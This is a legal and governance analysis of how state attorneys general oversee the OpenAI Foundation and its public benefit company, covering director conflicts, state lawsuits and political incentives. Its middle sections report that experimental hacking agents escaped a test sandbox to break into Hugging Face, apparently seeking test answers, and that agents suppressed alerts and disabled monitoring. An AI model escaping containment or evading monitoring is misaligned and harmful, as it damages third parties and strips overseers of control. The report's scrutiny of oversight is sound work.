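A much larger sum could depend on OpenAI's proposal that AI companies each give the federal government a 5 percent stake. OpenAI hasn't said where its shares would come from. If it issued new ones, every shareholder's stake would shrink by about a twentieth. If the Foundation supplied them all, it would give up shares worth about $43 billion at the March valuation, more than a fifth of its holding, while the other shareholders would lose nothing. The attorneys general would have good reason to object to that arrangement.

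### Directors' business ties

A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent. Whether OpenAI meets this condition depends on the definition. Sam Altman is the only one of the nine who works for the company, so on the loosest definition eight are independent. Not For Private Gain lists six who have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market:

- Altman has investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers.
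- Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot service Poe is a major customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers.
- Vélez and Vince run banks that are customers.

If all six ties counted, only three of the nine directors would be independent, and OpenAI would be in breach. Counting them all seems too strict, since a bank that buys software from OpenAI doesn't depend on the company. But OpenAI hasn't explained how the PBC's board decides which ties matter.

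Musk's trial revealed larger financial interests. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman has more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. About $1.7 billion of it is in Helion Energy, a fusion company that has been negotiating to sell OpenAI electricity. Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also own shares in the chipmaker Cerebras. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the California agreement.

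The coalition calls this a pattern of self-dealing, but the shareholdings alone don't prove misconduct. Directors can own shares in a supplier if they disclose them and stay out of the decision, and OpenAI may have needed the chips at that price. The agreement requires a conflict-of-interest policy, but OpenAI hasn't published the details, so outsiders can't judge whether these deals complied.

If the PBC overpaid a supplier by $1 billion, the Foundation would bear about $220 million of the loss through its shares. These interests could also affect safety, because a long pause in training would reduce OpenAI's need for chips and electricity. California's rules on self-dealing may not help much, because they cover a charity's own transactions and a court might not extend them to contracts signed by a company the charity controls.

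On May 12, 2026, ten attorneys general, led by Austin Knudsen of Montana, raised Altman's interests with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026), they asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings closely when it goes public and to make sure that it discloses conflicts of interest and deals with executives. They argued that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" of the stock because these funds invest in pooled funds that would have to hold it.

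The ten were protecting their states' pension savings, and probably none of them has authority over the Foundation. They may still get the public more information than the California agreement does. A company that sells shares to the public has to disclose its significant deals with its directors, and investors can sue if it leaves any out.

### How little of the supervision is public

Senior PBC staff have to be available to meet California's lawyers every three months, so there should have been about four meetings by now. Not For Private Gain could find nothing about how often the two sides meet or what they discuss.

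The magazine WIRED asked the California attorney general's office for its recent communications with OpenAI. The office refused in June 2026, citing laws that protect investigative files and certain other records, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO on the Heels of SpaceX and Anthropic* (2026). The refusal came a month before the Hugging Face attack became public. It is unclear from the refusal whether the office was already investigating a particular problem or treats all its supervision of OpenAI as an investigation.

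There are good reasons for some secrecy. OpenAI's staff would be less frank if their answers could be published, and a description of a security flaw could help attackers. But neither reason justifies hiding the dates of meetings or whether the state thinks OpenAI has kept a particular promise.

The public also can't tell how the office responds to complaints. In May, a coalition of nonprofits asked Bonta to commission an independent valuation of the Foundation's assets and to evaluate whether OpenAI was keeping its commitments, according to a press release from the Economic Security Project. He does not appear to have published a valuation or an evaluation.

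When the restructuring closed, Lee (2025) reported that the attorneys general of Delaware and California would continue to act as watchdogs. In *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, Baker (2026) reported that Delaware had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena after the attack. California sued the company. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public. If the Foundation's directors let money influence a safety decision, there might be no outside victim to report it, and the public would depend on the attorneys general to notice.

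The two offices could publish a yearly list of the conditions, with a sentence on whether OpenAI had met each one. That would reveal no trade secrets and would replace Not For Private Gain's eight presumptions with answers from officials who can demand the evidence.

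## What did the states do after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face?

Fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to stop the kind of test that led to the attack, three states issued subpoenas, and California sued. Where the legal basis is clear, the states used laws that apply to any business. None of them is publicly known to have relied on charity law or on the October 2025 conditions.

### The attack

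In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could hack. It ran them as agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction) and had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking computer systems. The agents were supposed to stay inside an enclosure with no route to the open internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently because it might hold the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and they reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI realized its own agents were responsible.

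### Letters and subpoenas

On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote to Sam Altman. They wrote that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They told the company to keep every document about the attack and any earlier incidents, and to protect employees who reported problems. They also asked it to stop tests that push models toward advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them safely.

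A letter like this can't force a company to stop anything. But if OpenAI destroyed documents after receiving it, a court could penalize the company for that in a later lawsuit. The request to stop testing also has a drawback, because a developer that never tests its models' hacking ability won't know how dangerous they are. The attorneys general partly allowed for this by asking for a pause rather than a permanent ban.

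Pennsylvania's attorney general, who supervises the Hershey Trust, was among the 15 signatories, but Delaware's and California's were not. The signatories probably have no authority over the OpenAI Foundation, so they had little choice but to cite general laws. Only Delaware and California could have used their powers over the charity instead.

Alabama followed with a subpoena on August 20 under section 8-19-9 of the state's code, part of its Deceptive Trade Practices Act. According to MLex (2026), Attorney General Steve Marshall wanted to know whether OpenAI's safety controls and oversight had violated the state's consumer-protection laws.

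The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) makes 16 requests, with answers due by September 14. Alabama asked OpenAI to name every employee who had raised concerns about the safety of model testing, and to provide all material on how it oversees its safety evaluations. The second request presumably covers the Safety and Security Committee's papers on testing, because the subpoena defines OpenAI to include the Foundation and its board members. A state can therefore use a consumer law to demand safety records from a charity it has no say over. The subpoena doesn't mention the 2025 conditions.

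California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the inquiry alongside the office's wider monitoring of whether AI companies obey California law. That sounds more like ordinary law enforcement than charity supervision, but it doesn't show whether Bonta relied on section 12588 of the Government Code, which covers charities, or on the broader power of state departments to investigate businesses.

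On November 2, Baker reported that Delaware had also subpoenaed OpenAI. The legal basis for this subpoena is unclear too, because Attorney General Kathy Jennings has a duty to protect the charity's beneficiaries and also enforces laws against consumer fraud. Delaware's director of fraud and consumer protection took part in the 2025 talks, so the same official may do both kinds of work. If Delaware used its charity powers, it would be the first state known to have done so over the attack.

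### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued the Foundation and the PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. The suit appears to be the first by a state over the attack, according to a BBC report cited in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

The first of California's two main claims is that OpenAI misled the public. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments while testing dangerous models in a flawed environment. The office also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped.

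The second claim is public nuisance, a very old legal doctrine that lets the state act against someone who interferes with a right the public shares. The usual examples are blocked roads and polluted rivers. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) explains Bonta's theory that OpenAI's conduct could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. That theory lets the state argue on behalf of people who have never used ChatGPT, although a judge may hesitate to apply the doctrine to a software experiment.

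California describes the Hugging Face attack as one of many incidents. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. The state says OpenAI's agents also attacked other targets, including foreign government databases that held health information, and gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

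The total of 80 is worrying but hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counts as losing control. An agent that looks up a forbidden web page and an agent that breaks into a hospital database might each count once. The gap between 80 and 27 matters more for the claim that OpenAI misled the public, if the 53 or more undisclosed incidents were serious enough for people to care about.

The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It says the company answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

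Only 47 days passed between the September subpoena and the lawsuit, and large companies often take months to hand over everything a state requests. Bonta could have asked a judge to enforce the subpoena first. By suing, he gained the right to demand documents and question witnesses under a judge's supervision, which may be more effective than sending more letters.

The dispute over documents also suggests that the 2025 agreement has not given California all the information it needs. The agreement's quarterly meetings with PBC staff don't entitle the state to a list of safety incidents, so California had to subpoena one.

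### What California wants from the court

California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and remove the danger to the public. It also wants civil penalties, the return of any money or property OpenAI obtained improperly, and any profits from the alleged violations.

The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and the total depends on what a judge counts as a violation. The following figures are only illustrations:

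| What counts as one violation | Number | Total for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each action the agents took against Hugging Face | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Each person misled by OpenAI's safety promises | 1 million | $5 billion |

The number of actions comes from Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint. The million people are hypothetical. The first total would be negligible for OpenAI, and the second would be only about a hundredth of a percent of its March valuation. Only a count based on customers would produce a penalty large enough to matter, and California would have to show that a great many customers were exposed to misleading statements.

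The profits may also be small. OpenAI wasn't selling the experimental models when they attacked Hugging Face, so California would have to connect the tests to money the company earned elsewhere.

A penalty against the Foundation would come out of charitable assets that Bonta is supposed to protect. He may have sued the Foundation mainly so that a court order would bind the body that chooses the PBC's directors. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably benefit the public more than any fine.

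### OpenAI's reply

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told Boone that the suit seems to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports since the attack, had strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with Bonta's office.

Pusateri's complaint has some merit as a policy argument, though other labs' problems wouldn't excuse OpenAI if it misled the public about its own. When OpenAI disclosed the attack in July, it and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had publicly admitted to containment failures, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. If states sue only the companies that disclose, others will have a reason to keep quiet. California's best answer is that it is also suing over what OpenAI didn't disclose.

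OpenAI's improvements since July could help it in court, because a judge is less likely to order changes that a company has already made. But according to Boone, OpenAI said in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. California can use this to argue that the danger continues.

The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta repeated his accusations in his weekly newsletter on November 22. As of early December, the court doesn't appear to have ruled. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer may not be due until mid-December or later.

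### Why California used general laws

The complaint's caption cites two laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the public-nuisance section of the Civil Code. Its opening account of the case doesn't mention charity law or the 2025 agreement, and news coverage of the suit doesn't describe any claim based on either.

That doesn't quite rule out a charity argument later in the complaint. The Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful" business practices, and California courts let the state use it to enforce other statutes. Bonta could cite a breach of charity law as an unlawful practice without listing it as a separate claim. But reporters would probably have noticed such a remarkable step against the country's largest charity.

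California's decision to sue the Foundation isn't evidence of a charity claim. In June, Florida's Attorney General, who has no special role in supervising the Foundation, sued both it and the PBC over ChatGPT's alleged harm to users. The suit relied on Florida's deceptive-practices law and common law.

Any state whose residents use ChatGPT can apply its consumer law to OpenAI, and many have. Florida's attorney general called the state's case the first state-led suit against OpenAI and Altman (Fortune, 2026). Later that month, several states jointly subpoenaed the company over user safety (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). By the time California sued in November, at least eight states were already suing over harm from ChatGPT. Federal consumer law also applies whether or not a charity controls the company. In October, the Federal Trade Commission demanded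 safety documents from OpenAI and from Anthropic, which no charity controls (*OpenAI Report Card*).

California also has SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the governor's emergency office within 15 days. But KQED reports that the requirement covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI therefore had no duty under SB 53 to report the attack.

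California's main options differ in what the state has to prove and what it can get:

| Legal power | Whom it covers | What California must show | What it can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Competition Law | Any business | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive practice | Court orders, penalties and repayment |
| Public nuisance | Anyone | Serious interference with a right the public shares | An order to end the danger |
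| SB 53 | Large AI developers | A breach of one of the law's specific duties, such as reporting serious incidents | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| Charity law | Charities and the people who run them | Misuse of assets or a breach of directors' duties | Repayment, removal of directors and other court orders |
| The 2025 agreement | The Foundation | A broken promise | Probably an order to keep the promise |

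One reason to choose the Unfair Competition Law is that the case is easier to prove. California has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive them. To prove a breach of fiduciary duty, the state would need to know what the directors had heard about the tests and how they responded. The law also sets a penalty for each violation, while the agreement has no penalties.

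This explains the claims California made, but not why it left out the others. A plaintiff can make several claims in one complaint, and lawyers tend to include any that seem plausible. The agreement's dispute clause even sends cases to the same San Francisco court.

The weakness of the conditions probably explains more. They mostly determine who oversees safety and what those people may consider. They don't require OpenAI to contain its models, monitor its tests properly or report incidents to the state, so an agent can escape a badly built sandbox without anyone breaking the agreement. Nothing public shows that a director put profit ahead of safety or that the PBC defied the Safety and Security Committee.

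Bonta may also be saving the charity claims for later. He has up to ten years to bring them, and the agreement preserves the state's other rights. The current suit could give him the board minutes and messages he would need for that case. The complaint also names "Does 1-100", a common placeholder in California for defendants the state hasn't yet identified, who could eventually include directors.

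Waiting is risky, however, because OpenAI will want California to give up every claim connected with the attack if the case settles. A broad enough settlement would cover breaches of charity law that the state had never fully investigated, so Bonta would need to exclude those claims explicitly.

There is little evidence that he has such a plan. Caitlin Noble, who handled Musk's request to sue in the state's name, isn't among the lawyers listed on the complaint, which weakly suggests that a different team is running the case and simply used the laws it knows best. A claim that OpenAI had broken the agreement would also have raised the question of whether Bonta should have negotiated a stronger one.

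California most likely chose these laws because it had good evidence of misleading statements and dangerous tests but little evidence about the directors. The state didn't need the 2025 conditions for its most serious action against OpenAI so far, though its choice of laws doesn't show that they are useless. It could have brought much the same case if OpenAI had been an ordinary company with no charity in control.

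### What the duty to consider only the mission would add

Bonta wrote in his newsletter that "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety." At most companies this would not be a legal violation, because directors usually may weigh safety against profit as long as the company obeys the law. But the PBC's directors would breach the company's charter if they weighed profit in a safety decision.

Suppose that in June a memo had warned that OpenAI's test enclosure was leaking and that repairs would delay a new model by six weeks, at a cost of $500 million in sales. OpenAI carried on testing. The value of this evidence would depend on what the PBC's directors knew and why they acted:

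| What happened | Effect on the current claims | Effect on a claim about the mission |
|---|---|---|
| The directors continued because they didn't want to lose the sales | Helps show that OpenAI knew about the danger | Close to proof of a breach |
| The directors continued because a less careful competitor might get ahead | Helps in the same way | Probably no breach, because this is a reason about the mission |
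| The directors never saw the memo | Still helps, because OpenAI's staff knew | No breach of this duty, but perhaps a failure to oversee the company |

The duty would therefore add most in the first case, but that case may be the least likely, because directors of a company with good lawyers seldom record that they chose revenue over safety. In the second case, California would have to argue that the stated reason was an excuse.

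The third case fits what the public knows about July, because employees seem to have made the main decisions about the tests. Delaware law does require directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor their company's most important risks. In 2019, the state's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for overseeing food safety.

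OpenAI is in a better position than Blue Bell because it has a committee for this purpose. California would probably have to show that the committee had ignored clear warnings, or that the directors had tolerated a system in which such warnings never reached the committee. The 80 losses of control could help show the latter. A board might reasonably miss one, but if it heard about none of the 80, it would be hard to argue that its reporting system worked.

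The duty could also limit OpenAI's defenses to the current claims. Judges often decide whether a business practice is "unfair" by weighing the harm it caused against the company's reasons for it. An ordinary developer could argue that slower testing would have lost it customers. OpenAI could make the same argument about its employees' decisions, but if its directors had approved the tests for that reason, they would be admitting that they breached the charter.

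A charity case could also lead to different remedies. In the current suit, a judge might order stronger containment or constant monitoring, which would address the failures of July 2026 but could be out of date within a year. In a case about directors' duties, the judge could remove directors who had breached them or require managers to report every escape to the Safety and Security Committee. Those remedies could improve decisions about risks that neither the state nor the judge had foreseen.

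However, California would probably have to enforce the duty through the Foundation, which could respond that it had no reason to suspect a breach by the PBC's directors.

Bonta may have an easier way to use the duty. OpenAI has publicly promoted its structure as the most mission-focused in the industry. If documents from the current case show that directors let money influence safety decisions, he could also cite OpenAI's statements about its governance as misleading to the public. He would then enforce the substance of the 2025 conditions through a consumer-protection law.

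## Do attorneys general have the staff, independence and incentives for the task?

Attorneys general can find enough lawyers to oversee one very rich charity, but their charity staff mostly understand finances, not how to assess whether an AI model is safe. They are independent of OpenAI, but each answers to voters in a single state, while the OpenAI Foundation's beneficiaries live everywhere. They also gain more from acting on a public scandal than from years of unpublicized monitoring.

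### How many people oversee charities

The best national count of staff is more than ten years old. For *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (2016), Lott, Boris and colleagues surveyed 61 state and territorial offices in 2013 and 2014, of which 92 percent responded, and interviewed officials from 39 offices. They promised the offices confidentiality, so they gave no staffing figures for individual states.

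They found about 355 people overseeing charities in 48 states and territories, including accountants, investigators and support staff.

| Full-time posts, or the equivalent | Share of states and territories |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 | 31 percent |
| 1 to 2.9 | 21 percent |
| 3 to 4.9 | 15 percent |
| 5 to 9.9 | 15 percent |
| 10 or more | 19 percent |

Nobody seems to have repeated the survey. The Urban Institute's *Regulation of Nonprofits and Philanthropy Project* lists a 2019 update to its legal research and a 2021 symposium, but no second staffing survey.

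A 2002 audit cited by Brody found that California had ten charity lawyers, each with about 8,200 registered charities. A lawyer who divided an 1,800-hour working year equally among them would spend about 13 minutes on each charity. More recently, Nonprofit Law Blog described a state charity registry with a registrar and more than 50 staff. But the registry mainly processes registrations and annual reports, and the staff count doesn't show how many lawyers investigate charities.

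Delaware doesn't appear to publish a count of its charity staff, but its consumer protection staff seem to do at least some of the charity work. This would be common, since Lott and colleagues found that 14 states and territories handled charities within a consumer protection division.

These averages are a poor guide to the oversight of OpenAI, because an attorney general doesn't have to give every charity the same attention. The Foundation held about $140 billion of the PBC's equity at the end of 2025, so an attorney general could easily justify assigning three lawyers to it full time. Most attorneys general also borrow staff from other divisions for charity cases, and California's Department of Justice employs more than a thousand lawyers.

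More staff wouldn't fix every failure. In 1995, the Foundation for New Era Philanthropy collapsed in Pennsylvania after promising to double the money that charities deposited with it. State officials had known about the scheme for about 23 months. Legislative investigators, whom Brody quotes, concluded that "enforcement was not a question of staffing". They thought the founder's rich and respected friends might have intimidated the regulators. OpenAI's chief executive can reach the attorney general by phone, so California's staff need to guard against the same deference.

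### What it takes to judge a safety decision

Charity lawyers are used to investigating finances. The California Department of Justice (2025) advertised for a lawyer to work on financial abuse, mismanagement and deceptive fundraising by charities. The California Department of Justice (2026) later sought an auditor with knowledge of charity law and nonprofit accounting. These skills would help the state check whether the Foundation had sold shares too cheaply or whether a director had profited from a contract, but not whether a model had behaved well in a test only because it recognized the test.

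The law makes the job somewhat easier because an attorney general doesn't have to prove that a model was dangerous, only that the directors were careless or put something else ahead of the mission. A lawyer can see from the minutes whether a committee met, asked for evidence and waited for the answers. But even a careless committee can produce tidy minutes, so the state also needs someone who knows what the committee should have asked.

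Outside experts can close much of this gap on questions of price or law, as Delaware's bankers and lawyers did in 2025. Cost isn't the main obstacle to doing the same for safety, since five specialists at $500,000 each would cost $2.5 million a year, less than 0.002 percent of the Foundation's holding in the PBC. But the Foundation has to pay for California's experts only when they review a change that requires advance notice, so the state would need its own budget for their other work.

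The state would also struggle to find suitable experts. Few organizations can test the most advanced models, and OpenAI has invited several of them to work inside the company. Those organizations know its systems well but depend on its permission to keep working there, which makes them awkward advisers for a state that might sue. Experts hired from elsewhere would need access to models and test records, which the 2025 agreement doesn't guarantee. The state could subpoena the records, as it did after the Hugging Face attack.

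An office also has to notice a problem before it can hire someone to examine it. One or two permanent technical staff who attended the quarterly meetings with OpenAI and read its safety reports would probably be more useful than a large team of consultants hired after an accident.

### Brody's argument about local interests

Brody worries more about attorneys general who use charities to help their own states than about those who do too little. Charities often begin with local donors and serve local people, so an attorney general can easily come to see all of a charity's property as belonging to the community around it. The attorney general may then fight a board that wants to move or spend money elsewhere. The board usually settles, because a public fight with the state could scare off donors.

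Hershey is Brody's main example, but there are others. In the early 2000s, Banner Health, a nonprofit based in Arizona, sold nursing homes in North Dakota and wanted to spend the proceeds in faster-growing states. North Dakota's attorney general sued to keep the money there. The legal claim was weak, and a judge dismissed the case in August 2003. The state appealed, and that December Banner paid $1 million to end the dispute. The attorney general said the money would go to health care in North Dakota.

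In an earlier case, New York's attorney general opposed moving a retirement home for sailors from Staten Island to North Carolina. Most of the residents had been born abroad, and fewer than 15 percent had lived in New York City shortly before entering the home. The judge allowed the move.

Attorneys general are sometimes right to keep charitable money local. Beryl Buck left oil stock to help the needy of Marin County, California, one of the richest counties in the country. When the stock grew from about $10 million to $400 million, the trustee asked to spend some of the income elsewhere in the San Francisco Bay Area. The attorney general objected and won, because Buck had clearly limited the gift to Marin. The same principle of following a charity's stated purpose means that an attorney general should resist any attempt to favor California with the OpenAI Foundation's money, since its founding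 purpose covers all of humanity.

Brody's most serious concern is that no state regulator has an interest in protecting the beneficiaries of a national or international charity. This concern closely fits OpenAI, whose stated mission is to benefit all of humanity. About one person in 200 worldwide lives in California, and about one in 8,000 lives in Delaware.

This could distort a safety decision. Suppose that blocking a model's release would cost California $1 billion in jobs and taxes but prevent an expected $20 billion of harm, spread evenly across the world's population. California's share of that harm would be only about $100 million. An attorney general who counted only Californians would want the model released, while one who represented the Foundation's beneficiaries would want it blocked. Even if California suffered 4 percent of the harm, roughly its share of the world economy, its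 loss would be $800 million, still less than the cost of blocking the release.

The bias matters less when a danger is very large or threatens the attorney general's own state. An attorney general doesn't need to care about foreigners to oppose a model that could shut down California's power grid. The bias matters most when caution would hurt local workers and the danger is mainly to people abroad.

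### What the headquarters promise means

The promise to keep OpenAI's headquarters in California is the clearest sign of the bias that Brody describes. The agreement that the California Attorney General signed credits OpenAI with thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefits for the state. It also refers to the expected benefits to California from "one of the largest nonprofits in the world". Neither passage requires the Foundation to spend its money in California, but a later attorney general could cite both when asking it to.

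Brody mentions a blunter bargain from 2004, when Oklahoma dropped a criminal fraud case against the telephone company MCI after the company agreed to help prosecute its former executives and add 1,600 jobs in the state over ten years. The attorney general's office argued that the state should benefit because the fraud had hurt the state's pension fund.

California has a better excuse, because its authority over the Foundation partly depends on OpenAI's presence there. But if OpenAI moved to Texas, the agreement would stay in force and a San Francisco court could still enforce it. If supervision had been the only aim, Bonta could have asked OpenAI to accept California's charity law for 20 years wherever it moved. The promise to stay also covers the PBC's headquarters, which brings far more jobs than the Foundation's.

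How much the promise about California jobs harmed the rest of the world depends on what Bonta gave up for it. If he got it on top of every safety term he could win, it did little harm. If he accepted a weaker safety term in exchange, people everywhere face more risk for the sake of jobs in California. Delaware's conditions offer some reassurance, because Jennings had no reason to trade safety for jobs in San Francisco and she ended up with nearly the same safety terms as Bonta.

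The promise may matter more later, because it ties California's finances to OpenAI's success. The state's top income tax rate is 13.3 percent, so if employees taxed at that rate made $10 billion selling shares, California would collect about $1.3 billion. An attorney general who wanted to stop a profitable model just before a stock market listing could expect pressure from other state officials who were counting on that money.

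### Elections and ambition

Voters kept both attorneys general in November 2026. Bonta had 63.6 percent of the vote in an early count, according to Daily Bruin's *Rob Bonta wins another term as California attorney general* (2026). Law360's *Calif. AG Rob Bonta Wins 2nd Term Over Michael Gates* called the result decisive. Bonta's opponent, Gates, is a Republican who had briefly worked in the Trump administration's Justice Department.

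Jennings easily won Delaware's Democratic primary in September (Bouthier, 2026, *Jennings easily wins Democratic primary for Attorney General*). Democrats then held every statewide office (Byrne, 2026, *Delaware Democrats deliver big wins in statewide races*), so Jennings will presumably begin a third term in January.

The officials who negotiated the conditions can keep enforcing them until January 2031 if they serve full terms. They know the agreements and the people at OpenAI. But unlike a newcomer, they have a reason not to look too hard for weaknesses in their own deal. Bonta can't run for a third term, and California has until 2035 to challenge the restructuring, so a successor who had no part in the deal may decide whether to do so.

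Elections are a weaker check on Delaware's attorney general than they might appear. Democrats have won every statewide race since 2016 (Baker, 2026, *Democrats sweep statewide elected seats; Republicans search for answers*), so a primary challenger is probably a greater threat to an attorney general than the other party's candidate.

Many attorneys general also want a higher office. Brody repeats the old joke that "A.G." stands for "aspiring governor". In California, Xavier Becerra, who was attorney general from 2017 to 2021, has been chosen as the next governor (Kuang, 2026, *California picks Xavier Becerra to replace Gavin Newsom as governor*). Of his two immediate predecessors as attorney general, Jerry Brown became governor and Kamala Harris became vice president.

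Political ambition could make an attorney general either easier or harder on OpenAI. Suing an unpopular technology company can win votes, but an attorney general who plans to run for governor also needs donors and doesn't want to be blamed for lost jobs. Brody predicts that elected attorneys general will avoid politically dangerous cases and take politically irresistible ones, even when those involve only a board's business judgment.

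Of the 39 offices that Lott and colleagues interviewed, 62 percent named fundraising abuses as a common area of enforcement, and only 36 percent named the way boards govern charities. An official quoted by Brody said offices spend so much time on fundraising because misconduct there outrages the public and people demand action.

The states' treatment of OpenAI follows the same pattern. They responded with subpoenas and a lawsuit when an attack by hundreds of AI agents made news around the world, but they haven't visibly responded to a missing annual report. Still, Bonta filed the lawsuit 13 days after the election, so he doesn't seem to have timed it to win votes, as Mike Fisher's opponents suspected Fisher of doing with his Hershey case.

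### Campaign money and lobbying

Political donors could influence an attorney general without funding campaigns for that office. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to Leading the Future, a political group that started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. An attorney general who hopes to run for governor or senator knows the group could spend heavily for or against them. This gives OpenAI's leaders potential influence, but it isn't evidence that money affected either state's decisions.

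During the 2025 review, Altman and the mayor of San Francisco could both call Bonta directly. California's nonprofits wrote letters and held meetings. Most of the Foundation's beneficiaries live in other countries and had no comparable access. A conscientious official can allow for this imbalance, but the process does not correct it.

Brody also found states trying to put local leaders and even political donors on charities' boards. Neither California nor Delaware is known to have chosen any of the Foundation's directors. Staying out of the selection kept political allies off the board but also left OpenAI's directors free to choose people they already knew.

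### The case for attorneys general

The attorneys general seem fairly well suited to the task compared with others who have tried to hold OpenAI to its mission. They own no part of OpenAI and, unlike Musk, don't work for a competitor. They can also lose an election, whereas the Foundation's directors choose their own successors. If OpenAI goes public, state pension funds will probably own its shares, which will weaken the attorneys general's independence a little. But a pension fund's small stake is a much milder conflict than a director's seat on the boards of both the Foundation and the company.

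The attorneys general also got results. OpenAI kept its nonprofit in control after talking to them, whereas Musk's lawsuit won no change to the company's structure. The nonprofits that petitioned Bonta had no power to sue on the public's behalf.

Attorneys general can also make up for small offices by working together. Most of the offices that Lott and colleagues surveyed take part in joint investigations. In 1998, 46 states reached a $246 billion settlement with the major tobacco companies, which shows that together they can take on a rich industry. In OpenAI's case, two states have authority over the same charity, so one can act if the other loses interest. If each had a 40 percent chance of overlooking a problem, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that both would miss it would be only 16 percent. The actual chance would be higher because the two offices share information and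 get much of it from the same company.

Mark Sidel, a law professor whom Brody cites, is less critical of the politics. He points out that the country chose to leave charity enforcement to elected officials and has few other institutions that could do it. On this view, Fisher's attention to the people of Hershey was not necessarily improper, even if it cost the school's trust hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone has to decide what is in the public interest, and voters can at least remove an attorney general who decides badly.

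That argument is stronger for Hershey than for OpenAI. People in Pennsylvania could judge what Fisher had done for the town. Nobody outside the United States can vote for Bonta or Jennings, and Californians had no official report on OpenAI's compliance before they voted. Pennsylvania's attorney general published yearly reports on charity enforcement in the late 1990s, which set a precedent for giving voters more information.

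### Federal limits on state AI laws

In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considers too burdensome. Canceling a state law normally takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, so an executive order can't do it alone. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and Congress does not appear to have passed a general ban since.

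Even a broad federal ban on state AI laws would probably not override state charity law. The duty to use charitable assets for their stated purpose long predates AI and applies to museums and hospitals as much as to OpenAI. Federal judges usually want clear language before concluding that Congress meant to displace a traditional state power. The 2025 proposal also made some allowance for generally applicable laws.

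The risk would depend on what a state asked for. If California sued because the Foundation had given away its Class N shares, the case would be about charitable property, and a ban on AI regulation would have little to do with it. A suit to enforce the Safety and Security Committee's right to halt a model would be less clearly outside the ban, although the state would only be protecting OpenAI's own rules about who decides. If an attorney general asked a judge to set testing standards for new models, OpenAI could fairly argue that the state was using charity law to regulate AI.

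The Constitution already limits how far a state can favor its own residents. In 1997, the Supreme Court struck down a Maine law that limited a tax exemption to charities serving mainly Maine residents. Brody treats the case as a limit on local bias in charity law because it applied the rule against discriminating in interstate commerce to a nonprofit summer camp. Banner Health made a similar argument against North Dakota, but a federal judge left it to the state courts, and the parties settled before those courts resolved it.

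OpenAI could try the same argument if California ever sued to stop it from moving its headquarters. OpenAI would have a harder time than Banner because OpenAI signed its promise voluntarily. But the promise allows a move that the mission requires, so a judge might never need to decide the constitutional question.

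## How are controlling foundations supervised without an attorney general?

In Denmark, a government agency supervises the foundations that control companies, and a foundation needs the agency's consent for some of its biggest decisions. A trust elects most of the board of Anthropic, the developer of Claude. No public official appears to supervise this trust, although the company and some of its stockholders can take the trustees to court.

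### The Danish supervisor

Denmark has about 1,300 foundations that run or control a business. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drugmaker Novo Nordisk with about 28 percent of its shares and 77 percent of its votes, nearly the same split as the Hershey trust had in 2002. The Carlsberg Foundation controls the brewer Carlsberg in a similar way.

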